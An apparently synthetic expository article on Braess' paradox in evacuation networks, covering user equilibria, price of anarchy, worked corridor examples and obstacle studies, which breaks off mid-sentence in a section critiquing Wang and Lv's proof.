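# Braess' paradox in evacuation networks: when an added escape route lengthens the evacuation

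## Selfish route choice and the original paradox

Braess' paradox is that adding a link to a network can slow every journey when travellers choose their own routes. This can happen even when the number of travellers stays the same and each takes the fastest route available. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published the result in 1968 with road traffic in mind. Later researchers found the same effect in electrical circuits and in weights hanging from springs and strings. In an evacuation, the new link would be a corridor, stair or door, and adding it could make everyone take longer to get out.

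### From a building to a network

An evacuation network is a building or area drawn as junctions (nodes) joined by corridors, stairs and doors (links), with starting points and exits. Francis and Saunders (1979), in *EVACNET*, drew one for an eleven-floor building of the US National Bureau of Standards, and explained the method on a toy building of three floors, with 20 people working on the ground floor and 16 on each floor above. The nodes are the workplaces, halls, stairwells and lobby. Each link has a travel time and a limit on how many people can pass in a ten-second period, and anyone over the limit waits. Going down one floor takes two periods, and at most 8 people per period can get from a hall into the stairwell. In the flow pattern that Francis and Saunders computed, all 52 people are outside after 90 seconds.

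Their program chooses everyone's route to empty the building as fast as possible. Francis and Saunders stressed that this gives planners a benchmark and does not describe how people behave in a fire. Braess' paradox concerns people who choose their own routes, so the calculation needs two additions.

One is demand: the number of people who must get out or, for a stream, the number arriving per second. Demand stays fixed throughout, since a new corridor does not put more people in the building. The other is a link time function, a formula giving the time to pass a link as a function of how many people use it. Wang and Lv (2025), in *Exploring Braess' paradox in pedestrian evacuation traffic*, derived one for corridors from a simple picture. People walk in single file, with a constant time gap h between one person and the next. The free-flow time t₀ is the time needed when nobody is in the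 way, and the xth person in the file needs t₀ + x·h. The mean over the whole file is then t₀ + x·h/2. A corridor of width w has room for several files side by side, each of width W, and the delay shrinks in proportion:

t(x) = t₀ + x·h·W / (2w)

If h is one second and the corridor fits two files, 40 people add 10 seconds to the mean time. The last person waits about 20 seconds, so a planner who cares about clearance time (when the last person gets out) will interpret the formula differently from one who cares about total person-time (the sum of everyone's times).

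### Two ways to split a crowd

When the travel time on a link depends on its load, the fastest route depends on which routes other people choose. In 1952 the road researcher J. G. Wardrop stated two criteria for how traffic might divide among routes. Nagurney and Boyce (2005), in their *Preface to "On a Paradox of Traffic Planning"*, trace the modern terms to these criteria.

A user equilibrium is a split of people over routes in which nobody could get out sooner by changing route alone. Write fᵣ for the number of people on route r, and Tᵣ for the time that route takes under the current loads. For any two routes r and s with the same start and the same destination,

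Tᵣ ≤ Tₛ whenever fᵣ > 0.

All routes in use therefore take the same time, and an unused route takes at least as long. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Braess paradox* defines the paradox as an increase in this common time when a route is added. The definition also applies to a building with several exits if they are all joined to a single imaginary node called "outside".

A system optimum is the split that makes total person-time as small as possible. With xₐ people on link a, it solves

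minimise C = Σₐ xₐ · tₐ(xₐ).

The two splits can differ because a person choosing a route counts only his or her own time. Suppose five people are using a link whose travel time is one minute for each person on it. A sixth would spend six minutes on the link and delay each of the other five by a minute, adding 11 minutes to the group's total. More generally, at load x, a newcomer spends t(x) and adds x·t′(x) to the others' total time, where t′ is the rate at which the link time rises with load. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, use the fact that if people counted both terms, their selfish choices would produce the system optimum.

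The price of anarchy measures the gap:

price of anarchy = C(user equilibrium) / C(system optimum).

A value of 1 means that free choice adds nothing to the total travel time. Roughgarden and Tardos credit the name to the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou. The ratio is well defined because, when link times are continuous and never fall as load rises, an equilibrium always exists and all equilibria have the same total travel time.

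### Ten travellers and a shortcut

Lassarre, Schadschneider and Tordeux (2025), in *Exploring the Braess Paradox*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Ten travellers go from O to D, through either A or B. Each route has a narrow link, which takes 1 minute per traveller using it, and a wide link, which takes 10 minutes however many people are on it. The narrow links run from O to A and from B to D.

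Five travellers take each route, and everyone needs 5 + 10 = 15 minutes. Nobody gains by switching, since a sixth person on either route would need 6 + 10 = 16. The total is 150 person-minutes, and no other split gives a lower total.

Now a cross-link with zero travel time opens from A to B. A person at A can still spend 10 minutes on the wide link, or cross to B and join the five people on the narrow link to D, which will then take 6 minutes. Crossing saves that person four minutes, because the whole trip takes 5 + 6 = 11 minutes instead of 15. But the five people already using the narrow link lose a minute each, so the group's total travel time rises by one minute.

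Others have the same reason to switch. The table follows them as equal numbers leave the two old routes.

| Travellers on the cross-link | Minutes via the cross-link | Minutes on an old route | Mean minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 (for the first to try it) | 15 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 16 | 18 | 16.8 |
| 8 | 18 | 19 | 18.2 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 (for anyone who goes back) | 20.0 |

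The first people to switch save time. When four people use the cross-link, they take 14 minutes, compared with 15 for everyone before it opened. When six use it, they take more than 15 minutes, but the old routes take even longer.

With all ten travellers on O–A–B–D, no one can shorten their own trip by switching back alone. Both narrow links hold ten people, so the trip takes 20 minutes. A traveller who returns to the route through A still shares the first narrow link with the other nine, which takes 10 minutes, and then spends 10 on the wide link. The route through B also takes 10 + 10 minutes. Either switch would save the other nine a minute each, but not the person who moved, because one of the narrow links on the nine's route would have one user fewer. The 15-minute trip returns only if the travellers move together, and each of them would then have the same reason as before to take the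 shortcut.

Strictly speaking, returning to an old route takes exactly as long as staying on the new one. With ten people there are therefore a few other equilibria, in which one person remains on one of the old routes, or one on each, and everybody takes between 18 and 20 minutes. The usual theory avoids such ties by assuming a very large number of travellers, each with a negligible effect on the load.

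A planner who assigned routes could never do worse with the cross-link than without it, because the planner could leave it empty and use any split that was possible before. The same is true of a link added to any network. In this example, leaving the cross-link empty is optimal, so the optimal total stays at 150 person-minutes while the equilibrium total rises from 150 to 200. The price of anarchy therefore rises from 1 to 4/3.

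### From Pigou's carts to Braess

Arthur Pigou described the inefficiency of selfish route choice in 1920, in the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare*. In his example, two roads lead to the same place, and carts left alone spread out until both are equally troublesome to drive. Moving a few carts from one road to the other might greatly relieve the first and hardly burden the second. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, reprints the passage and argues that Pigou was less interested in traffic than in showing that industries with diminishing returns produce too much and need a tax. Frank Knight replied in 1924 that a private owner of the congested road would charge the efficient price anyway, and Pigou dropped the roads from the second edition. Transport economists took up the example again in the 1950s.

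Lassarre and colleagues give Pigou's book too much credit when they write that it "revealed" the paradox. Pigou compared two ways of using the same two roads, so his example cannot show that adding a road does harm.

Braess took that step after a 1967 seminar by W. Knödel in Münster; according to Nagurney and Boyce, he was 29 and knew neither Wardrop's criteria nor the 1956 book in which Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten had given them a rigorous mathematical form. He independently developed concepts close to both criteria. His "critical" flow is the user equilibrium. His "optimal" flow minimises the slowest traveller's time, and he remarked that using the mean instead would change little. J. D. Murchland introduced the paradox to English-speaking readers in 1970, and a full translation, *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), appeared 37 years after the original.

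Braess's own example has less tidy numbers than the one with ten travellers, but it shows that a cross-link can slow everyone down without being instant or attracting the whole crowd. The demand is 6. The two narrow links take 10 units of time per unit of flow, the two wide links take 50 plus the flow, and the cross-link takes 10 plus the flow. Without the cross-link, 3 go each way and everyone needs 30 + 53 = 83. A driver who then tried the cross-link would need only 30 + 10 + 30 = 70. With the cross-link open, traffic settles with 2 on each of the three routes, and everyone needs 92, about 11 percent more. That loss is smaller than in the example with ten travellers, and it depends on demand. With 2 or 20 in place of 6, the equilibrium in this network is as good as the optimum.

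### How much harm one link can do

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that, in any network where every link time is linear (a fixed part plus a part proportional to load), total person-time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum.

The same bound implies that an added link can raise the equilibrium total by at most a third. The equilibrium total after the addition is at most 4/3 of the new optimum. The new optimum is no larger than the old one, since the planner can leave the link empty, and the old optimum is no larger than the old equilibrium total. The ten travellers' total rises from 150 to 200 person-minutes, which is exactly a third and therefore the largest increase possible in a linear network.

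If link times can rise more steeply than a straight line, and need only be continuous and never fall as flow increases, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that the equilibrium total still never exceeds the optimal total for twice the demand, but that bound is of little help in designing a staircase. It therefore matters whether travel times in real corridors rise linearly. Wang and Lv argue that they do, because pedestrian traffic is unlikely to break down under heavy load in the way road traffic does. That seems a safer assumption for an orderly crowd in a corridor than for a crush at a door.

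### Where an evacuation departs from the theory

The equilibrium predicts where route choices settle, and Braess and colleagues justify it by assuming that drivers have "perfect information from experience". Roughgarden and Tardos likewise suggest that daily rush-hour commuters come closest to it. An evacuation happens once, so people cannot learn from repeated trips which route is fastest. For this reason Pel, Bliemer and Hoogendoorn (2011), in *Modelling Traveller Behaviour under Emergency Evacuation Conditions*, call the user equilibrium inappropriate for evacuations by road, and expect more short-sighted choices, which respond to present conditions without anticipating later ones. Regular drills might supply some of the missing experience. The assumption that people choose selfishly, however, may fit evacuees better than commuters, because people in danger have a strong motive to save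 their own time and will not meet the same strangers at the same junction the next day.

The definition also requires people to compare routes, which a visitor to a stadium or shopping centre cannot do if they know only the way they came in. Staff who walk the building every day come much closer to meeting this requirement. Limited knowledge can protect a crowd, because people who do not know about a cross-link do not overload it. But if every sign points to the cross-link, people who know no other route will fill it faster than they would if they compared travel times.

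Braess also assumed steady flows, whereas evacuees arrive in one burst that soon dies away. Wang and Lv argue that the burst favours the static model, which treats demand as a fixed total, and they point out that steady-state queueing formulas fail in such conditions. Demand is indeed fixed, but it does not follow that travel times even out across routes. The first people to leave find every link empty and the last find queues, yet a travel-time function that depends only on the total number of users gives both the same time.

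These doubts count against the equilibrium as a description of evacuees, but the bad outcome can arise with much less foresight than the theory assumes. Suppose each of the ten travellers knows the floor plan and ignores the other nine. Walking alone, each would need 2 minutes by the cross-link and 11 by either old route, so all ten choose the cross-link and each takes 20 minutes. Without the cross-link, the two old routes would look equally good. If each traveller tossed a coin to choose between them, the average time would be 15.5 minutes.

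## What counts as a longer evacuation, and what counts as Braess' paradox

With the cross-link open, all ten travellers need 20 minutes instead of 15, so their evacuation is longer by any measure. In a real building, people get out one after another, and a change that helps most of them may delay the last. Researchers also use "total evacuation time" for two different quantities. Wang and Lv mean the sum of everyone's times. Pastor, Garcimartín and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental proof of Faster-is-Slower in multi-particle systems flowing through bottlenecks*, mean the interval between the first person through the door and the last.

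### Person-time, clearance time and the fire engineer's clock

Tᵢ is the time at which person i gets out, counted from a common start. Total person-time is the sum of all the Tᵢ, and clearance time is the largest of them. The table gives invented times, in seconds, for five people leaving an existing building and two altered versions of it.

| | Existing layout | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|---|
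| First person out | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Second | 50 | 30 | 65 |
| Third | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| Fourth | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Last | 80 | 100 | 75 |
| Total person-time | 300 | 250 | 340 |
| Clearance time | 80 | 100 | 75 |

Layout A lowers total person-time by a sixth and raises clearance time by a quarter. Layout B does the opposite. The comparison also depends on when the clock starts. Pastor and colleagues start theirs when the first person passes the door, which suits a test of how well people flow through a door. With these numbers, though, layout A would then take twice as long as the existing layout (80 seconds against 40), partly because the first person gets out sooner.

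A user equilibrium based on mean times may not be an equilibrium for the last person out. Suppose two corridors lead to separate exits, with free-flow times of 10 and 20 seconds, and people walk through each in single file. They divide so that Wang and Lv's formula gives a mean of 40 seconds in both, which is a user equilibrium in the model. The last person in a file waits twice as long as the average person, so the shorter corridor clears after 70 seconds and the longer one after 60. The last person in the shorter corridor would have got out sooner by taking the longer one.

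Fire engineers start counting earlier. Required safe egress time (RSET) runs from the start of the fire until the last person reaches safety, and engineers usually estimate it as a sum:

RSET = detection time + warning time + pre-movement time + movement time

The required safe egress time (RSET) is the sum of detection, alarm, pre-movement and movement times. Pre-movement time is what people spend working out what is happening and getting ready to leave. Engineers compare RSET with the available safe egress time, after which smoke or heat makes the way out unusable. Braess' paradox affects the movement time, which layout A raises from 80 to 100 seconds, or 25 percent. If the other three terms total 180 seconds, RSET rises from 260 to 280 seconds, or about 8 percent. The extra 20 seconds still matter if the safety margin is smaller than 20 seconds.

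Which measure to use depends on how the danger grows. Suppose a hazard harms everyone still inside at a rate r(t). A person who leaves at Tᵢ has then suffered

H(Tᵢ) = ∫ r(t) dt, from 0 to Tᵢ,

and the group's harm is the sum of these. With a constant rate, harm is proportional to total person-time, and layout A is the best of the three. If the rate grows in proportion to t, harm rises with the square of the exit time, and layout A still comes out ahead of the existing layout. If the rate grows with t², harm rises with the cube, and layout A becomes about 4 percent worse than the existing layout. The last person's 100 seconds now outweigh everything the other four gained.

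In the extreme case, the building is safe until a deadline and deadly afterwards. With a deadline of 90 seconds, only layout A leaves anyone inside, and clearance time is the right measure. But with a deadline of 55 seconds, the existing layout leaves three people inside, layout A two, and layout B all five, so clearance time ranks the three layouts in exactly the wrong order. Clearance time is a good guide only when everybody should be able to get out in time.

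### Four conditions

A change of layout can slow a crowd in several ways, and most of them have nothing to do with selfish route choice. Adding a link to an evacuation network produces Braess' paradox if the evacuation takes longer, by a stated measure, and four conditions hold:

1. The same people start from the same places at the same times.
2. The new link does not narrow any existing link.
3. People are at a user equilibrium both before and after the change.
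4. The delay comes from people changing routes, and not from physical obstruction.

The comparison keeps demand the same because more people will slow the evacuation of any building, whatever its layout. Wang and Lv object that demand is not fixed in an emergency, and give this as a reason not to expect much from closing corridors. Nobody knows beforehand how many people will be inside, but a modeller can still compare the two layouts at each level of demand. The paradox may appear at some levels and not at others.

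The ban on narrowing existing links excludes changes that add one route by taking space from another. If a new stair takes up half a landing, the building may empty more slowly even if a planner assigns every route, which cannot happen when the old links are unchanged. In the simulations in *Room evacuation through two contiguous exits* (2016), one opening two doors wide always emptied a room faster than two doors a metre apart with the same total width, and took half as long when people tried to move at 6 metres per second. An architect who replaces the wide opening with the two doors adds an exit to the plan but only rearranges the existing capacity.

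Without the equilibrium condition, a comparison would mix the effect of the added link with the effect of people using it badly. The condition applies to how people end up divided among the routes, regardless of how they chose them. For example, the ten travellers who ignored one another still ended up at an equilibrium.

A simulation can test whether rerouting causes the delay by opening the new link, keeping everyone on their old routes, and checking whether anyone is slower. In a pure network model nobody can be, because link times depend only on loads and the loads have not changed. The rerouting condition therefore holds automatically in such a model, as long as demand stays the same and no old link loses width. In a real crowd, people on their old routes may still slow down at a new junction to look around, or push harder because an exit has come into view. If a new corridor draws too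 many people to a narrow door and the door clogs, the clog results from rerouting, so the case is still Braess' paradox. A network model can represent such a door as a link whose time function rises steeply.

### Obstacles in front of exits

In 2003 the crowd modeller Roger Hughes suggested that well-placed obstacles could increase the flow through an exit. *Macroscopic modeling and simulations of room evacuation* (Twarogowska, Goatin and Duvigneau, 2013) calls this an inversion of Braess' paradox, because an apparent loss of capacity increases the flow. *Qualitative behaviour and numerical approximation of solutions to conservation laws* (Andreianov, Donadello and colleagues, 2015) omits "inversion" and calls the effect Braess' paradox for pedestrians.

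The model is a straight corridor with an exit at the end. The exit can pass 0.21 units of people per unit of time when the crowd in front of it is thin, but only 0.1 when the crowd is dense. The whole crowd is 3.75 units, so it would need about 18 units of time to leave at the full rate and 37.5 at the reduced rate. Without an obstacle, the evacuation takes 29.496 units of time. The obstacle is a second constriction further back, with 15 percent more capacity than the exit. At the best position, it cuts the evacuation time by 18 percent, to 24.246, because it holds people back and delays congestion at the exit.

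Andreianov and colleagues tried the obstacle in 190 positions, and it shortened the evacuation in only nine, all next to one another. When the obstacle was slightly closer to the starting crowd than these, congestion formed around it and the evacuation took longer than with no obstacle.

This corridor has only one route, so removing the obstacle delays people without changing their route, and the rerouting condition fails. In another simulation, Andreianov and colleagues replaced the obstacle with a stretch of corridor where people walk more slowly, at 88 percent of normal speed at the slowest point. The evacuation time fell to 20.945, a larger reduction than the obstacle gave. Twarogowska and colleagues also cite an experiment with grains flowing out of a silo, which also involves no choice of route. An obstacle at the right height above the outlet reduced blocking by a factor of a hundred.

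Results with people are mixed. *Introduction of Frictional and Turning Function for Pedestrian Outflow with an Obstacle* (2009) describes an experiment in a Japanese television studio in which fifty people left through an exit 50 centimetres wide. Placing a column 20 centimetres thick in front of the exit raised the outflow significantly. The paper attributes this to three people competing for the exit at a time instead of four. Outflow was higher still when the participants walked out in a line.

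*Two dimensional outflows for cellular automata with shuffle updates* (2015) puts the gain in flow from an obstacle at about 30 percent for crowds in strong physical contact, but nobody has confirmed this systematically because such trials are dangerous. In more normal conditions the gain is 4 to 6 percent, and an obstacle of the wrong size or in the wrong place reduces the flow. *Influence of Pre-bottleneck Diversion Devices on Pedestrian Flow* (2022) cites a trial in which a 45-centimetre board in front of an 82-centimetre door slowed the evacuation when the gap between the board and the wall was narrower than the door. According to work cited in *Faster and safer evacuations induced by closed vestibules* (2022), the outflow depends on the crowd density next to the door. This agrees with the corridor model and would explain why small changes in the obstacle's position matter so much.

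### An obstacle that changes routes

Some obstacles work by changing where people go, which makes them harder to exclude. Cristiani, Priuli and Tosin (2014), in *Modeling rationality to control self-organization of crowds*, simulated a room 50 metres square with one entrance, two exits and a large fixed block. About 88 people enter over 25 seconds. They know the room and take the quickest path for someone walking alone, so they all head for the same exit. The room takes 120.60 seconds to clear.

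Cristiani and colleagues then used a search program to choose the size and position of an extra obstacle. The best one divided the crowd between both exits and cut the clearance time to 99.00 seconds. The search started from an obstacle that also divided the crowd but raised the time to 125.55 seconds, because people jammed around it. In a larger test, with 3,500 people on a simplified university campus, an obstacle reduced the time from 599.40 to 571.05 seconds.

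Removing the extra obstacle from the room looks very much like Braess' paradox, but it fails the equilibrium condition. The removal opens up floor space and narrows nothing, yet the same people take longer because they all use the same exit again. This is not an equilibrium because people in the queue could have got out sooner through the other exit, which stood empty. When Cristiani and colleagues made the walkers respond to congestion as it developed, the crowd used both exits without any extra obstacle and cleared the room in 95.85 seconds. They also note that Twarogowska and colleagues could not reproduce the paradox in a comparable model whose walkers avoid congestion.

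### Pushing, extra people and mistakes

In the faster-is-slower effect, a crowd that tries harder to get through a narrow door can take longer. Dirk Helbing, Illés Farkas and Tamás Vicsek predicted it in 2000 from a simulation of 200 people and a door one metre wide. *Revisiting the paper "Simulating dynamical features of escape panic"* (Haghani and Ronchi, 2023) recounts that raising the speed at which people wanted to move first shortened the evacuation and then lengthened it. According to Helbing's later review, *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems*, the evacuation starts to lengthen when that speed exceeds about 1.5 metres per second. People then jam in arches across the door and leave in bursts when an arch breaks.

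Pastor and colleagues tested the prediction with about 95 volunteers and a door 69 centimetres wide. The volunteers left as fast as they could under three rules: no contact, soft contact, or soft pushing. As they competed harder, the mean time between one person leaving and the next grew only mildly, but long blockages became much more common. The same pattern appeared with sheep hurrying through a barn door and with glass beads on a vibrating slope.

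Other experiments gave different results. Haghani and Ronchi cite one in which people told to leave forcefully, but without aggression, got out considerably faster than people told to be patient. Door width may partly explain the difference. Gershenson and Helbing (2015), in *When slower is faster*, cite a study of aircraft evacuation in which competitive behaviour slowed people at narrow doors and sped them up at wide ones. Either way, the effect involves no new link or second route. People change how hard they push but not where they go, so the effect doesn't meet the rerouting condition.

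New roads often disappoint because they create extra demand, attracting trips that people would not otherwise have made. In a building, the nearest equivalent is a hall that gains a third door and then a licence for a larger audience. If 1,200 people take longer to leave by three doors than 1,000 took by two, the demand condition fails. The fair comparison is between two doors and three with the same 1,000 people. People who come over from another staircase in the same building are not extra demand, since they have only changed route. A study that models only one wing could easily confuse them with extra demand.

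Mistakes can also make a new corridor harmful. Suppose an uncrowded corridor leads outside in 10 seconds, and a new one beside it takes 20. If one person in ten takes the new corridor by mistake, the mean time rises to 11 seconds. The equilibrium condition fails, because each of those people could have saved 10 seconds by taking the other corridor. Nobody has delayed anybody else, and a good map would solve the problem, whereas the ten travellers with the cross-link would still need 20 minutes even if they all had perfect maps.

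Persistent errors are harder to classify. If people always misjudge travel times a little and at random, they may settle into a stochastic user equilibrium, in which everyone takes the route that seems fastest to them. Wang and Lv count an increase between two such states as Braess' paradox. Such an increase could come from congestion, from misjudgement alone, as in the two corridors, or from both. One way to tell is to shrink the errors towards zero and see whether the increase remains.

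### The case for a wider usage

The modellers who use the name more loosely have a reasonable argument. An open floor has no separate links, and a column in front of a door both blocks people and makes them walk around it, so obstruction and rerouting are hard to separate. The effects also share a structure. *Effects of individual attitudes and motion decisions in room evacuation models* (2016) compares faster-is-slower to a social dilemma in which each person gains by hurrying, but everyone loses when all of them hurry. Gershenson and Helbing call Braess' paradox a "complementary phenomenon" to effects of this kind in road traffic.

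The argument can go further than these papers take it, because people can choose selfishly when to walk as well as which route to take. In the corridor of Andreianov and colleagues, each person presumably does best by walking to the exit at once, while the crowd would do better if some people waited. A planner who could tell people when to walk would not need the obstacle, just as a planner who assigns routes does not need to close the cross-link. Seen this way, the obstacle corrects a selfish choice of timing, and "inversion" is a fair word for it.

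The narrow definition is still more useful for decisions about corridors and stairs, because clogging and overused routes need different remedies. Wang and Lv also set obstacle studies apart, because they deal with physical mechanisms, not network design. Widening a door may cure clogging, but it will not show whether people would overuse a new passage between two staircases. Closing a passage does nothing for a door that jams because people push. A designer who read that Braess' paradox had shortened an evacuation by 18 percent might take it as evidence for closing a corridor, even though the model behind that figure had only one corridor and closing it would have trapped everyone.

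## Which layouts and crowd sizes make a new corridor harmful

In the ten-traveller example, the cross-link took no time to cross and travel on the wide links never slowed, so the example gives little idea of what would happen in a building. Real corridors take time to walk, and people move more slowly as the corridors fill. The lengths and widths of the corridors determine whether a new one can slow a crowd at all, and at which crowd sizes.

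The five-link network is the simplest layout to test. People start at r and leave at s. Corridors r–a and b–s are short and narrow, while r–b and a–s are long and wide. The old routes, r–a–s and r–b–s, each use one narrow corridor and one wide one. The cross-link joins a and b, and people can walk it in either direction, so it adds both a shortcut, r–a–b–s, through the two narrow corridors and a detour, r–b–a–s, through the two wide ones.

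Wang and Lv's corridor formula can supply the link times once its constants have values. They set the free speed at 4 metres per second, which is a run, and chose the other constants to match the mean times in their own trials: a gap of 0.8 seconds between people and 0.4 metres of width for each file. A corridor ℓ metres long and w metres wide, with x people using it, then takes

t(x) = ℓ/4 + 0.16·x/w seconds,

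where 0.16 is half of 0.8 × 0.4. These values come from a model in which people misjudge travel times. A user equilibrium without such errors fits the trials best with a gap of 1.1 seconds and files 0.3 metres wide, which only changes 0.16 to 0.165.

The formula gives mean times, so the results below concern total person-time, not clearance time. Adding the link times along a route assumes that people wait again in each corridor, which may not happen when queues form one after another.

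### How the shortcut shifts the crowd

Let A, B and C be the seconds that each extra person adds to the mean time on a narrow corridor, a wide corridor and the cross-link. A is then 0.16 divided by the width of a narrow corridor, and B and C follow in the same way. Let G be the time that the shortcut saves over an old route in an empty building:

G = (wide length − narrow length − cross-link length) / 4.

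Without the cross-link, a crowd of D people divides equally between the old routes. If F is the free-flow time of an old route, everyone needs

T₀ = F + (A + B)·D/2.

Now suppose that z people take the shortcut, half of them from each old route. Each of them gives up a wide corridor and walks through a second narrow one instead. Each narrow corridor therefore gains z/2 people and each wide corridor loses z/2. A person who stays on an old route walks through one of each, and now needs

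T₀ + (A − B)·z/2.

If A is larger than B, the shortcut slows the people who do not take it. At a user equilibrium with all three routes in use, every route takes the same time, so the people on the shortcut are delayed just as much. The cross-link's own congestion, C, affects the result only by changing how many people choose the shortcut.

To find that number, compare the times. The shortcut takes F − G + A·(D + z) + C·z, because each narrow corridor holds (D + z)/2 people and the shortcut passes through both. Setting this equal to the time on an old route gives

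z = (2G − (A − B)·D) / (A + B + 2C).

When A is greater than B, fewer people take the shortcut as the crowd grows, and nobody takes it once D reaches 2G/(A − B). If G is zero or negative, nobody takes it at any crowd size.

For a small crowd the formula gives a z larger than D, which means that everyone takes the shortcut. This happens when D is below G/(A + C). The trip then takes F − G + (2A + C)·D, which exceeds T₀ once D passes G/(1.5A + C − 0.5B). The cross-link is therefore harmful for

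G/(1.5A + C − 0.5B) < D < 2G/(A − B),

provided that G is above 0 and A is above B.

Zverovich and Avineri (2012) derive the same range in *Braess' Paradox in a Generalised Traffic Network*. Their result extends one by Pas and Principio (1997), who showed in *Braess' paradox: Some new insights* that the paradox occurs in Braess's network only at intermediate levels of demand. The earlier result covers the case where the narrow links have no free-flow time and the cross-link congests at the same rate as the wide links.

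The examples from the first section can serve as a check. For the ten travellers, A is 1, B and C are 0, and G is 10, so the cross-link is harmful between 6.7 and 20 people. For Braess's numbers, A is 10, B and C are 1, and G is 40, so the harmful range is 2.6 to 8.9. This range includes his demand of 6 and excludes both 2 and 20.

The delay is greatest at D = G/(A + C), the largest crowd that goes entirely by the shortcut, where each person loses

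G·(A − B) / (2·(A + C)).

This delay is never more than half of G. A shortcut that saves eight seconds in an empty building can therefore delay each person by at most four seconds in a crowded one. The ten travellers had the maximum delay, losing five minutes to a shortcut that could have saved ten.

### Four ranges in one building

Suppose the narrow corridors are 10 metres long and 1 metre wide, the wide ones 60 metres by 4, and the cross-link 10 metres by 4. Then A is 0.16, B and C are 0.04, and G is 10 seconds. The cross-link is harmful for crowds of about 39 to about 167 people.

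| People | Mean time without the cross-link (s) | Mean time with it (s) | People who use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.5 | 14.7 | all 20 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 25.5 | all 50 |
| 100 | 27.5 | 29.2 | 29 |
| 150 | 32.5 | 32.9 | 7 |
| 200 | 37.5 | 37.5 | nobody |
| 400 | 57.5 | 53.6 | 64, in the other direction |

With fewer than 39 people, the cross-link shortens the evacuation. With 50 people, the route through it takes 25.5 seconds, with 10.5 in each of the two narrow corridors and 4.5 in the cross-link. Switching back to an old route would take just as long (10.5 + 15 seconds). If the cross-link were closed, everyone would need only 22.5 seconds.

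As the crowd grows beyond 50, more people return to the old routes and the harm shrinks. At 167 people, the second narrow corridor adds as much waiting as the shortcut saves in walking, and the cross-link is empty from there up to 250 people. Beyond that, the narrow corridors are so slow that some people choose the detour, although in an empty building it takes 15 seconds longer than an old route. The detour speeds up the old routes because it moves people from narrow corridors to wide ones, whereas the shortcut slowed them down by moving people the other way.

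With 50 people, a planner could still bring the mean time down to 21.9 seconds by sending 14 of them through the cross-link and dividing the rest equally between the old routes. But the 14 would get out in about 18 seconds and the others in about 23, so people on the old routes would want to switch. Above 83 people, even a planner would leave the cross-link empty. Pas and Principio likewise found that a new link may fail to reduce total travel time even if travellers pay for the delay they cause others.

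The example also shows the danger of testing a layout only when the building is full. If the building holds at most 240 people, an engineer who tests only that number will find the cross-link harmless, because nobody uses it, but with 60 people inside it would slow everyone down.

### What changes in width and length do

Widening the narrow corridors is the most direct remedy, but the effect is mixed until they match the wide ones. Widening them from 1 metre to 2 shifts the harmful range from 39–167 people to 71–500, so it covers more crowd sizes, but the worst delay falls from 3 seconds to 1.7. At 4 metres, A equals B and the harm disappears.

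Narrowing the cross-link from 4 metres to 1 lowers the smallest harmful crowd to 26 people and leaves the largest at 167. The worst delay falls to 1.9 seconds, because the cross-link becomes slow and fewer people crowd into the second narrow corridor. No width removes the paradox altogether. Zverovich (2018) proves more generally, in *The Likelihood of Braess’ Paradox in Traffic Networks*, that the rate at which the cross-link congests in the five-link network does not affect whether some crowd size produces the paradox.

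The cross-link's length does matter. At 50 metres the shortcut is as long as the old routes, so G is zero and nobody has a reason to take it. A corridor between staircases on opposite sides of a building is therefore less likely to be harmful than a door between neighbouring staircases, provided the long corridors are no longer than the alternative through the new link.

Walking speed strongly affects these results. At 1.25 metres per second instead of 4, the shortcut saves 32 seconds in an empty building. If people still follow each other at the same interval, the harmful range moves to between 123 and 533 people and the worst delay rises to 9.6 seconds. If the intervals lengthen in proportion, the range returns to 39–167 people and the worst delay is still 9.6 seconds. A harmful range appears in each case, so its existence is a firmer result than its exact limits.

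### Corridors that do not come in matching pairs

Few buildings have two identical narrow corridors and two identical wide ones. Zverovich and Avineri analysed every possible pattern of use in a five-link network with a one-way cross-link, where the travel time on each link can be any linear function of the number of people using it. They found that the paradox occurs only if people use both old routes before the cross-link opens and some use the cross-link afterwards. If everybody already takes one route and would not gain by switching to the other, adding the cross-link cannot slow them down.

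Zverovich reduced the general conditions to three inequalities. With corridor times of Wang and Lv's type, the first is a condition on widths. The paradox is possible only if the product of the widths of r–a and b–s, the two old corridors that the shortcut uses, is smaller than the product of the widths of r–b and a–s, which it bypasses. For example, if r–a is 1 metre wide, b–s is 3 metres wide and the two bypassed corridors are each 2 metres wide, the products are 3 and 4, so the shortcut can do harm even though it uses the widest of the four corridors.

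The other two inequalities concern walking times in an empty building. They hold if a person at a reaches the exit sooner by crossing to b than by taking the long corridor, and a person bound for b gets there sooner through a.

The order of the corridors matters as well as their sizes. If both narrow corridors lead out of the starting hall and both wide ones lead to the exit, the products are equal, and junctions a and b are equally far from the start and from the exit. Nobody gains by crossing between them, and Zverovich and Avineri prove that the paradox cannot occur, whatever the demand. The risky layout has a bottleneck early on one route and late on the other, with a shortcut that creates a path through both.

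None of this depends on travel times that rise in a straight line. Colombo and Holden (2016), in *On the Braess Paradox with Nonlinear Dynamics and Control Theory*, give a condition for the symmetric network that works for any continuous link times that never fall as load rises, as long as the narrow or the wide links respond to load at all. It compares three times:

1. the time on an old route when the crowd divides equally and nobody crosses,
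2. the time on the shortcut when everyone takes it,
3. the time for one person who returns to an old route while everyone else stays on the shortcut.

If the first time is the shortest and the third the longest, everyone ends up on the shortcut and takes longer to get out than they would without it. With 45 people in the building above, the three times are 22.0, 23.7 and 24.7 seconds. An engineer with measured corridor times could compare them in the same way without fitting a formula.

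### A proof that leaves out the shortcut

Wang and Lv used the same formula but concluded that, under a user equilibrium, "no geometric modification leads to the emergence of Braess' paradox". Their proof covers symmetric five-link networks in which the cross-link is as long as the narrow corridors and as wide as the wide ones. The building with the four ranges meets both restrictions, so it is a fair test of their claim.

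The proof has three steps. Wang and Lv first divide the crowd equally between the old routes. They then calculate the crowd size at which a route through the cross-link starts to attract people, which is

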